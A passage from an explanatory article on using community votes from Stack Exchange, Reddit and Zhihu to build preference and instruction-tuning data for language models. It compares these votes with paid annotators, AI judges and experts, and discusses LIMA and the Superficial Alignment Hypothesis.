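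Even so, the annotators disagreed a lot at first. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, it started at 0.465. Clearer guidelines, further checks and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the most disputed responses raised it to 0.791. In total, the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

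A developer who finds that Stack Overflow users disagree about what an upvote means can discard some pairs, but can't clarify the instructions and ask the voters to try again. HelpSteer2's separate ratings make it possible to check what the annotators were rewarding. Helpfulness had a 0.94 correlation with correctness and only a 0.06 correlation with verbosity.

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 70B on several datasets and tested the resulting preference models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, a set of comparisons by volunteers, and 73.9 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The smaller WorldPM model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs scored 84.4 on a similar test. It had a tenth of the parameters and started from a newer language model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but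 ten thousand careful pairs seem able to train a preference model as well as several hundred thousand pairs of votes.

Carefully annotated pairs are expensive. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.41 annotators for each of about 21,000 responses, or 73,000 sets of marks. At the 10 to 70 cents per annotation that the Skywork team estimated for its own data, these would have cost $7,000 to $51,000. The true cost was probably higher, because each set covered five qualities and went through at least two human reviews.

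HelpSteer2 excludes prompts containing code because its annotators had no expertise in programming. It also excludes prompts in languages other than English. Stack Overflow's voters are strongest in programming, and recruiting a thousand programmers to compare answers about databases and compilers would cost far more than recruiting general annotators.

Using language models to label data avoids the cost of experts and, to some extent, the shortage of them. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 judged the responses. Developers have more control than with votes because they can write the criteria into the judge's instructions, then correct the criteria and rerun the judge if needed. Among models trained on such data, ArmoRM has the highest RewardBench score that Wang, Dong and colleagues list, 90.8 per cent, with only 8 billion parameters.

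NVIDIA was concerned about a legal drawback. Providers of commercial language models often forbid customers to use the outputs to develop competing models, so a company that trains its assistant on UltraFeedback takes a risk. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore released HelpSteer2 under a licence that allows commercial use. Stack Exchange's licence also allows commercial use, but it requires credit, and anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence. SHP is less secure legally, because the Stanford researchers collected it under Reddit's terms for automated access, without a direct agreement with the company, and Reddit's users own what they wrote.

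For programming and mathematics, developers can often use verifiable rewards instead of preference data. In the example of the accountant's script with the decoding error, a test that checks whether every euro sign survives would reject the accepted one-line fix, however many people had upvoted it. But somebody has to think of that test, and no test can decide which of two correct explanations is easier to follow. Votes do contain some information about that.

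| Source of labels | Size | Cost | What the developer can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Tens of millions of pairs | Downloading and cleaning | Which pairs to keep |
| Paid raters (HelpSteer2) | About 10,000 pairs | Tens of cents or more per annotation | Prompts, criteria and raters |
| AI judges (UltraFeedback) | About 100,000 pairs | Around one cent per pair at 2026 prices | Prompts, criteria and judge |
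| Tests and rules | As many tasks as have checkable answers | Mainly writing the tests | The definition of a correct answer |

### Use and supply in 2026

Open recipes for preference models now tend to rely on paid or AI judgements. In May 2025, NVIDIA's researchers compared the successor to HelpSteer2 with models trained on datasets they considered strong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) names three of these datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, but not SHP or StackExchange Paired. WorldPM, released the same month, is the major exception, and it used votes to prepare the model for training on better data.

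Vote datasets are also used in research on training methods. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examines how often 16 open language models give the preferred response a higher probability, and includes Stack Exchange preferences among its six datasets. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which steers a language model by editing its internal representations, takes 1,000 test examples from SHP. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also evaluates on SHP, and describes the preferred response as "annotated as more helpful by Reddit users".

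That description overstates the labels' authority, since the Stanford researchers inferred them from scores and posting times. The difference may not matter much to a researcher comparing two algorithms, but it matters a good deal if someone treats a higher score on SHP as evidence that an assistant is more helpful.

These datasets are also ageing. SHP contains only posts from before 2023, so it has no votes on software, laws or scientific results that appeared later. A developer could collect newer votes, but Stack Overflow no longer gets many new questions. At the July 2026 rate of 1,304 questions a month, it would take more than six years to collect 100,000 pairs, the number used to train StackLLaMA's preference model, even if every question yielded a usable pair.

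In practice it would take longer, because most questions on the network get only one answer and many answers get no votes. Readers can still vote on the millions of older answers, and Stack Overflow's new free votes may encourage more of them to do so. Those votes could correct some outdated rankings, but they can't show what programmers think of an answer about a tool released this year if nobody has asked about it on the site.

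## Top-voted answers as examples to imitate

Instruction tuning needs only one good answer to a question, so it can also use the many questions that can't supply a preference pair. Votes help a developer find that answer, but the score then plays no further part. For a question q and an answer made up of tokens t1, t2, t3 and so on, training minimises

loss = −ln P(t1 | q) − ln P(t2 | q, t1) − ln P(t3 | q, t1, t2) − …

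When a model is trained to imitate top-voted answers, an answer with a score of 2,000 counts no more than one with a score of 10. The loss also weights every token equally, so the model learns the author's greeting, jokes and digressions along with the solution. Voters may have liked an answer despite its rambling introduction, but a model that imitates the answer learns to ramble, so developers who train models on forum answers tend to filter them for style as well as votes.

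### How LIMA chose its examples

The best-known case is LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, whereas StackLLaMA's imitation stage used Stack Exchange text in bulk. They used no preference model and no reinforcement learning. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the examples:

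| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | 274 |
| An existing collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers trusted votes on some sites more than on others. They considered good Stack Exchange answers similar enough to an assistant's to collect automatically. On Reddit, they found that witty or sarcastic comments often beat serious ones, so they picked the stories by hand from the most upvoted posts. They took 70 questions from Reddit's general question forum for testing but didn't use the answers, because the top ones weren't reliable.

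The Stack Exchange filter had six steps:

1. Divide the sites into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, leaving out five niche sites, and draw 200 examples from each group.
2. Sample the sites with a "temperature" of 3, which gives small sites a better chance.
3. Within each site, take the highest-scored questions whose titles make sense on their own.
4. Take the top answer to each question, provided its score is at least 10.
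5. Discard the answer if it has fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, uses words such as "I" or "my", or refers to other answers.
6. Remove links, images and other web formatting, but keep code blocks and lists.

In the usual form of temperature sampling, a site's chance of selection is proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is its number of questions and τ is the temperature. A site with a million questions is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a site with 1,000 at a temperature of 1, but only ten times as likely at a temperature of 3. Without this step, programming questions would have crowded out those about cooking and travel.

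An invented example illustrates the effect of the later steps. Someone asks a cooking site why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The top answer has a score of 64 and is 1,500 characters long. It explains that the starch in bread slowly forms crystals, that this happens fastest a little above freezing, and that a freezer almost stops it. It also links to an article on food science.

| Change to the answer | Result |
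|---|---|
| None | Passes, but loses its link |
| It opens with "I ran a bakery for ten years" | Fails, because it uses the first person |
| It adds "as mentioned in the other answer" | Fails, because it refers to another answer |
| It gives the same explanation in 400 characters | Fails, because it is too short |
| It scores 8 because few people saw the page | Fails, because its score is too low |

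None of these changes makes the explanation less accurate. Ten years in a bakery might be a reason to believe it, and the link the filter removes would have let a reader check it. But an assistant has never run a bakery and can't see the other answers on the page, so copying those phrases would teach it to say false or meaningless things.

The filter would handle the accountant's decoding error badly. Only the general guide to encodings would be eligible, because it had the highest score, and the filter would keep it if it had no more than 4,096 characters. The two sentences about euro signs would fail on rank, score and length.

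### How well the model did

Zhou and colleagues showed crowdworkers 300 prompts, each with one response from LIMA and one from another model, and asked which was better or whether neither was significantly better. The crowdworkers preferred LIMA's response or found neither significantly better in 43 per cent of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. The study used the versions available in April 2023, all of which are long obsolete.

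The figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because the researchers trained the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, even though it was trained on only 1,000 examples.

The test may have somewhat favoured LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but they acknowledge that the groups had been in contact and shared some ideas. The researchers graded 50 responses themselves, rating half excellent and failing six. Of these responses, 43 were to prompts that resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that didn't, 20 per cent of the responses failed and 45 per cent were excellent.

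Stack Exchange also helped LIMA learn to hold a conversation. The researchers added 30 dialogues to its training data, 20 of them adapted from comment chains on the site. In ten test conversations, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46.

One observation suggests that the model was doing more than learning to reproduce the forum. As training went on, it became worse at predicting 2,000 Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, but ChatGPT gave the model's own responses higher grades. Getting worse at unseen text is normally a sign that a model is memorising its training examples. Because the grades rose anyway, the researchers couldn't rely on this measure to decide when to stop training, and chose the final version by reading responses to 50 other prompts.

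### Were the votes responsible?

Zhou and colleagues trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different sets of examples to find out which features of the data mattered. ChatGPT then graded five responses to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones.

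It is unclear whether the votes caused this half-point difference, because the filtered set differed in several ways at once. Its questions and answers had higher scores, but it also had no very short answers, no first person and no references to other posts. ChatGPT's grading instructions reserve the top grade for responses that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and give a 5 to an insightful but poorly organised response, so the difference could come largely from presentation.

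A fairer test of votes would apply the same length and wording rules to both sets and vary only the scores. Zhou and colleagues didn't run this test, so their result supports the filter as a whole but doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

The comparison with wikiHow has a similar problem. Filtered Stack Exchange examples gave significantly better results than the same number from wikiHow. The researchers attributed this to Stack Exchange's more varied questions, since all wikiHow prompts are how-to questions, but acknowledged that the sites differ in other ways. In LIMA's data, for example, wikiHow responses are more than three times as long.

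They also tried up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples, and the grades hardly changed. A larger sample may have to include questions from further down each site's list, so a small loss of quality could have hidden some benefit. Still, if thousands more well-liked answers don't visibly help, the size of the vote archive matters much less for imitation than for training preference models.

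Examples chosen without any votes can work at least as well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca's data, all written by an OpenAI model. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on these and another on LIMA's examples. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on long responses won 46.3 per cent and the LIMA version won 28.3 per cent; the rest were ties.

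The two models wrote responses of similar length, so GPT-4's tendency to rate long responses higher doesn't explain this result. LIMA's training examples were more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones. LIMA was competitive on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 until Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 improve the long Alpaca responses. The improved set beat LIMA by 59.9 to 20.2 per cent on average across three base models.

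It is less clear why length is such a good guide. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more for a model to learn and are harder to memorise. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers some support. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a model's internal activity into separate features, and reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of Alpaca texts and the number of features they activate. However, a longer text has more chances to activate a feature, so some correlation would appear even if the extra words taught the model nothing useful.

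### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. A small set of good examples should then be enough for this later training.

The hypothesis affects what a model can learn from top-voted answers and how many of them a developer needs. If it is right, the answer about bread mainly shows the model how to explain something clearly, and won't teach it about starch if it doesn't already know. A developer would then need only a few hundred such answers. If the hypothesis is wrong, a larger supply could teach the model new skills, and errors in the answers would do more harm.

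Early results depended on how the models were tested. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on LIMA's examples did well when GPT-4 judged their open-ended responses, but did worse on standard benchmarks than models trained on about 56,000 to 59,000 short, quiz-like examples. Models trained on a few thousand of the quiz-like examples did as well on the benchmarks as those trained on the full set, but GPT-4 rated their responses poorly. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind improved results on both tests. A small set can therefore be enough, but mostly for tasks similar to its examples.

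A stronger challenge came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Formatting mistakes on mathematics problems mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the researchers added more examples.

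Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, the LIMA version answered 14.7 per cent correctly and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent. Yet when they asked GPT-4o which responses were better, using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA version 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics version 0.24 per cent of the time.

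That is a serious problem for the original evidence, because LIMA's good results also came from judges comparing responses. Here the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the sums wrong. Human judges might have done better, and GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts. But a high win rate doesn't show that a model has learned to solve the problem.

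Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They took the original Llama 2 models and trained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to match the predictions of Meta's finished chat models. Because everything before that layer stayed the same, they treated whatever it learned as a change of style. They also tested versions trained on LIMA. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

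| Version of Llama 2 7B | School mathematics, % correct | Factual questions, % true and informative | Harm score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7 | 34 | 3.84 |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 42 | 4.63 |
| Only the last layer trained | 14.0 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Meta's chat model | 23.0 | 68 | 1.00 |

Across the two model sizes tested, the last layer alone recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78 per cent of the improvement on factual questions and 58 per cent of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, the model with this layer set out the cost of some pastries in neat steps, like the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

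The LIMA version became slightly better at mathematics and facts but more likely to give harmful answers. The increase in harmful answers is plausible because LIMA's examples came mainly from forums, where people who write top-voted answers nearly always try to do what the asker wanted. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 prompts were toxic or malicious and called for a full or partial refusal.

The most recent defence redefines the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information someone must add to a model to make it good at a task:

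C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and its length includes all of these in compressed form. Under this definition, the hypothesis is true if many tasks that need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

Some of the programs they found were very short. The original models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised one of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. For instruction following, the models reached their best results with slightly more than 1.25 megabytes, compared with the terabytes used in pretraining.

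Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the definition. A good score on a task can require little information and an excellent score much more, so continued improvement with more examples doesn't refute the hypothesis. They also found that training only the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, so it is a poor measure of superficiality.

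These are good replies, but they defend the hypothesis partly by weakening it. The definition sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how low a "high" score can be. The method also finds only upper limits on program length, since someone might find a shorter program. Some gains also needed a lot of information. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

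The experimental results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A little training can bring out a lot of ability a model already has, and further gains in reasoning require more data suited to the task. A few hundred top-voted answers can therefore teach a model to write like a good forum contributor, but they are a poor way to improve its mathematics.

### Forum answers on a larger scale

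Larger sets of forum answers can also improve reasoning. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built WebInstruct, a dataset of 10 million questions and answers from the web. They trained a small classifier on 100,000 questions from quiz sites and used it to find 18 million similar pages. A language model, Qwen-72B, then extracted about 5 million questions with their answers. Qwen and another model, Mixtral, rewrote these and filled in missing explanations.

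Forum discussions made up 13.27 per cent of the result, and exam-style material from educational sites made up the rest. The researchers compared the two by training the language model Mistral 7B on each part separately:

| Test | Before training | Forums only | Educational sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.7 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
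| Science and technology (MMLU-STEM) | 51.4 | 54.7 | 54.3 |
| Applying theorems (TheoremQA) | 17.3 | 21.0 | 23.2 |
| School science (ARC) | 77.6 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

Forum answers improved every result, although educational sites did better on four of the five tests. These results aren't evidence for using votes, because the method doesn't filter answers by score or acceptance. The tests resemble exam questions, which probably favours the educational sites.

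Stack Exchange makes up a much larger share of *WebInstructSub* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a smaller version of the dataset. Its documentation lists 1,484,630 pairs from the mathematics site and 317,209 from science sites, together 77 per cent of the total. These 1.8 million pairs are more than 13.27 per cent of 10 million, which is about 1.33 million, so forum pairs must be counted differently in the two descriptions.

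The Chinese dataset *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did use votes to select answers from Zhihu, a general question-and-answer site. The researchers started with 10 million entries. Requiring more than 50 upvotes left 2 million, and filtering out sensitive or harmful keywords left 100,000. GPT-4 then graded these from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the roughly 8,000 that scored above 8. Human reviewers chose the best 5,600, though the paper's overview gives a total of 8,837 for Zhihu.

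GPT-4 thus rejected about 92 per cent of the answers, even though each had more than 50 upvotes. This doesn't prove the voters wrong, since GPT-4 has its own preferences, but Liang and colleagues clearly didn't consider upvotes sufficient. For SegmentFault, a Chinese site similar to Stack Overflow, they considered only answers that the asker had accepted and that had at least five upvotes. They excluded posts from before 2019, because older programming answers may be out of date, and reviewed the rest by hand.

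They trained Qwen2-7B on each source separately and had GPT-4o grade the results on about 200 prompts. Some of the scores were:

| Training data | All tasks | Brainstorming | Closed questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| Zhihu | 63.7 | 89.6 | 36.1 | 80.0 |
| SegmentFault | 58.6 | 68.5 | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| wikiHow in Chinese | 30.2 | 28.5 | 20.9 | 47.9 |
| Ruozhiba | 83.5 | 95.8 | 82.6 | 87.1 |

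Zhihu's answers made the model much better at brainstorming but worse at closed questions, which usually call for a short, definite answer. You would expect this from imitating a site where people write at length. Accepted answers from the programming site didn't improve the model's code, but there were only 458 of them and few test prompts involved code. The poor result for wikiHow fits LIMA's finding that examples drawn entirely from how-to articles are too uniform.

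The best-performing source was, surprisingly, Ruozhiba, a forum known for puns and trick questions. Liang and colleagues credit its wordplay and logical traps, but the forum supplied only the questions. The researchers took the titles of its 500 most upvoted threads, removed those unsuitable as questions, and had GPT-4 answer the rest, retrying until it avoided the trap. The model trained on this data therefore imitated GPT-4 and was graded by another GPT-4 model, which may explain more of its lead than the puns do.

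### What rewriting keeps

The datasets differ in how much of the community's judgement reaches the model:

| Source | What votes or acceptance selected | Who wrote the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers in LIMA | The question and the answer | A forum user, with links and images removed |
| Zhihu and SegmentFault answers in COIG-CQIA | The answer, before further checks | A forum user, sometimes with a reviewer's edits |
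| Ruozhiba questions in COIG-CQIA | The thread that supplied the question | GPT-4, with human checks |
| Forum answers in WebInstruct | Nothing | A forum user, then Qwen or Mixtral |

Selecting an answer with GPT-4 adds a second judgment of its quality without changing the text that voters approved. But if a developer chooses answers by score and then has a model rewrite them, the votes are evidence only for the parts that stay the same, which may include the main idea, and not for new wording or added steps.

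Rewriting often improves forum answers. In one WebInstruct example, someone asks why a line has the same equation whichever of two points is used to work it out. The original answer thanks another user, then goes straight to the final equation. The rewritten version drops the thanks and adds intermediate steps, which makes it more useful to imitate.

Rewriting went wrong in another example, where a user wanted a tool to draw a Venn diagram automatically from a list of relations between sets. The rewritten question left out most of the relations, and the rewritten answer suggested updating the software or consulting the community. The original answer was little more than a link, so there was little to preserve, but the new one contains generic advice that neither the original author nor any forum reader had endorsed.

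Adding a missing explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One multiple-choice question in WebInstruct asks which of four statements doesn't contain biased language. The given answer uses a slang word for "cheated" that comes from a name for Roma people. The rewriting model kept this answer and added an argument that the word doesn't target any particular group. Yue and colleagues present this as a successful rewrite and praise the added explanation.

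Human reviewers also checked 50 rewritten examples and found that 78 per cent had improved, while 10 per cent (five examples) contained new false or unsupported content. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 22 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, 10 million pairs would include about 300,000 answers with errors that weren't on the original page.

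## How far votes agree with judgements of helpfulness

Training on votes makes sense only if the answer with the higher score is usually the more helpful one. Researchers have checked this by comparing votes with the judgements of askers, subject experts and paid raters, and with scores from other preference models. All of these are sometimes wrong too, so their agreement with votes is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree with each other.

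### How often two judges agree

While evaluating LIMA, Zhou and colleagues measured how often judges agreed on which of two responses was better. Crowdworkers and researchers compared the same 50 pairs of responses, and could choose either response or call a tie if neither was significantly better. For each pair, two judges earned one point if their verdicts matched, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they chose different responses. Agreement was 82 per cent between two crowdworkers, 81 per cent between a crowdworker and a researcher, and 78 per cent between two researchers. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often, at 78 per cent with crowdworkers and 79 per cent with researchers.

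The half points make the judges' agreement look slightly better than it is, since two people picking at random among the three verdicts would score 56 per cent. With only 50 pairs, each figure could easily be several points off, so the differences between the groups mean little.

Agreement of around 80 per cent is still a useful yardstick. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability p. The earlier formula for a preference model's measured accuracy then becomes

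agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.80 when p is 0.89. Even perfect labels would then match a single judge only 89 per cent of the time, and votes that matched a judge 80 per cent of the time would be as good as a second judge. No paid rater could meet a standard of 100 per cent, so developers have no basis for expecting it of votes.

### Askers and voters

The cheapest check is to compare the two judgements that the site already records. Ellmann and Schnecke (2018), in *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow*, used a copy of the site from May 2014, with over 7 million questions and 12 million answers. Among accepted answers that had at least one competitor, 18.45 per cent did not have the highest score. Askers and voters therefore agreed on the best answer about 82 per cent of the time. (The paper gives the number of disagreements once as 58,293 and once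 as 182,333 out of 988,255. Only the second comes with a total that confirms the percentage.)

The 82 per cent agreement looks as good as that between LIMA's judges, but it overstates how far askers and voters agree independently. *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow* (Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues, 2015) studied every post from the site's launch in 2008 to September 2014 to find out whether askers follow voters or voters follow askers. According to a summary of its results in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), once an asker had accepted an answer, users voted for it over rivals whose scores had been similar or higher. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found no influence of an answer's score on its acceptance. Some of the 82 per cent therefore comes from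 voters endorsing a choice they could already see.

Chance also accounts for some of the agreement. Many questions have only two answers, so a random pick would often match the asker's choice. Accepted answers that tie for the highest score also seem to count as agreement, and ties are common on pages with few votes. Even picking the longest answer, regardless of its content, can match the asker's choice fairly often. In one of the datasets in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest one 63 per cent of the time.

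When askers and voters disagree, they seem to want different things. Ellmann and Schnecke read 20 accepted answers that had competing answers and found that askers often chose one with a code example, whereas voters valued background information such as links to other resources. In their larger sample, answers of more than 50 words were more likely than average to be accepted, but only those of more than 75 words earned above-average scores. Ellmann and Schnecke suggest that askers are content once an answer lets them get on with their work, while voters value extra information for future use.

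Some researchers now treat votes and acceptance as separate kinds of preference. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses 16,001 Stack Overflow answers to study acceptance, 12,202 to study votes, and another 23,498 to study bounties, which are reputation points that the asker or another user offers for a good answer. The bounty task compares the winning answer only with others to the same question, so differences between questions can't explain the result.

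Given the agreement rate, a developer would usually select the same answer by acceptance as by score. But agreement doesn't show that the answer is good, because askers and voters can both be wrong, so tests that use judges from outside the site are more useful.

### Votes against experts

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history, and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. In 65 pairs, both answers were written by people and one had more upvotes. Another 75 paired a highly upvoted human answer with one by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

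| Field | Experts | Preferred the human answer with more upvotes, % | Preferred GPT-3 to a highly upvoted human answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 76.7 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 2 | 50 | 65 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Economics | 2 | 60 | 90 |
| Law | 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Technology | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| History | 3 | 80 | 24.4 |
| Average | | 62.4 | 61.8 |

The experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4 per cent of the time. With 65 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 50 to 74 per cent. The results for single fields are much less certain. The 40 per cent for technology, for example, comes from one person, who agreed with the voters on four pairs out of ten, so it is almost no evidence about votes on programming.

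The experts also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, on the same scale as the kappa used for HelpSteer2, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. If experts choose each of two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.50 means two of them agree on 75 per cent of pairs. By the formula above, each would then pick the better answer about 85 per cent of the time.

The measured-accuracy formula also gives a rough estimate of how often the votes were right. If an expert is right 85 per cent of the time and agrees with the votes on 62.4 per cent of pairs, the votes picked the better answer in about 68 per cent of pairs. The votes were better than chance but clearly worse than a second, equally accurate expert, who would have agreed with the first on 75 per cent of pairs.

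This calculation assumes that every pair has a better answer. Xu and colleagues doubt that, because their experts often weighed completeness or clarity differently without either expert being wrong. They recommend asking about such qualities separately instead of for one overall choice.

Experts notice things that other judges miss. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' justifications with 50 by crowdworkers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 cases for the experts and 6 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Both groups cared most about whether the answer was easy to understand. Reddit's voters probably resemble the crowdworkers more than the experts, but many Stack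 Overflow voters are programmers, so their votes may reflect more expertise.

Good expert judgements are expensive. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and cost $3.25, and the 260 judgements cost $845 in total. This helps explain why experts have checked only a few dozen of the millions of vote pairs.

### Votes against paid raters

Rosset and colleagues tested how well Stack Exchange votes match judgements of helpfulness. They gave paid raters detailed guidelines on what makes an answer useful, relevant, truthful, well supported and thorough, then asked which of two answers they preferred, without allowing ties. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

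| First answer | Second answer | Pairs | Raters preferred the first, % | GPT-4 preferred the first, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted human answer | Worst human answer | 134 | 79.1 | 94.0 |
| Top-voted human answer | Answer to a related question | 422 | 73.9 | 93.1 |
| Top-voted human answer | ChatGPT answer with false claims added | 556 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| Top-voted human answer | ChatGPT answer | 556 | 42.8 | 52.7 |

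The raters agreed with the voters on 79.1 per cent of pairs in the first row. This is higher than Xu and colleagues' 62.4 per cent, but the test was easier because it compared the best answer on each page with the worst, whereas Xu and colleagues only required one answer to have more upvotes than the other. A developer who trains on every pair with different scores should expect agreement closer to 62.4 per cent.

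The second row makes 79.1 per cent look better still. The raters rejected answers to a different question only 74 per cent of the time. A few of those answers may have been useful anyway, but GPT-4 rejected 93 per cent of them, so many of the raters' choices were probably careless. Such raters would be unlikely to agree much more often even with perfect votes.

The raters were worse at spotting falsehoods. For the third row, ChatGPT broke one of its own answers into claims, made each claim false but believable, and reassembled the answer. The raters preferred this false answer to the top-voted human answer 39 per cent of the time. If votes and paid raters disagree about a technical answer, it isn't safe to assume the raters are right.

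### Top-voted answers against chatbots

Both studies found that judges often prefer a chatbot's answer to one that voters liked. In one of Rosset and colleagues' comparisons, raters chose ChatGPT's answer over the top-voted one 57 per cent of the time. When ChatGPT could use search results, this rose to 63 per cent.

The raters tended to favour believable falsehoods, which suggests that some of this preference was for polish. GPT-4 favoured the human answers over ChatGPT's unaided ones by a narrow margin, though its training data may have included these pages and their votes.

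Xu and colleagues' experts seem to have preferred GPT-3 about as often, 61.8 per cent of the time, but that average weights every field equally. Counting all 145 judgements equally lowers it to about 54 per cent, mainly because three historians judged 15 pairs each and usually chose the human answer. The history answers were by far the longest, at 356 words on average, and the history questions were the most complex.

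In another pair, the question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The human answer gave a single theory, that growth of the skull and muscles stretches the tissue over the top of the head. GPT-3's answer included both a hormone and the environment. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered more than one cause, but pointed out that both answers had left out genetics.

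These models are several generations old, and a current assistant would probably win more often. The best answer on a page may therefore be worse than what a language model now writes. This doesn't make the votes wrong, since voters never saw the chatbots' answers. But a preference model trained on votes must rate answers that are better than its training examples and written in a different style.

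### What a model trained only on votes got wrong

Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model only on Stack Exchange scores. It gave low ratings to ChatGPT answers that people liked, and on average rated ChatGPT answers with good supporting evidence below human answers written for a different question. They blame noise in the votes, the unfamiliar style of machine-written text, and the fact that people rarely post completely irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange, so the model had seen hardly any in training.

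Their remedy was to write down principles, which they call axioms, and make training pairs that illustrate each one:

| Axiom | The model should prefer | To |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | An answer with more votes | An answer with fewer votes |
| 1. Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| 2. Groundedness | A ChatGPT answer that uses relevant search results | A ChatGPT answer written from memory |
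| 3. Truthfulness | A ChatGPT answer | A version with believable false claims |
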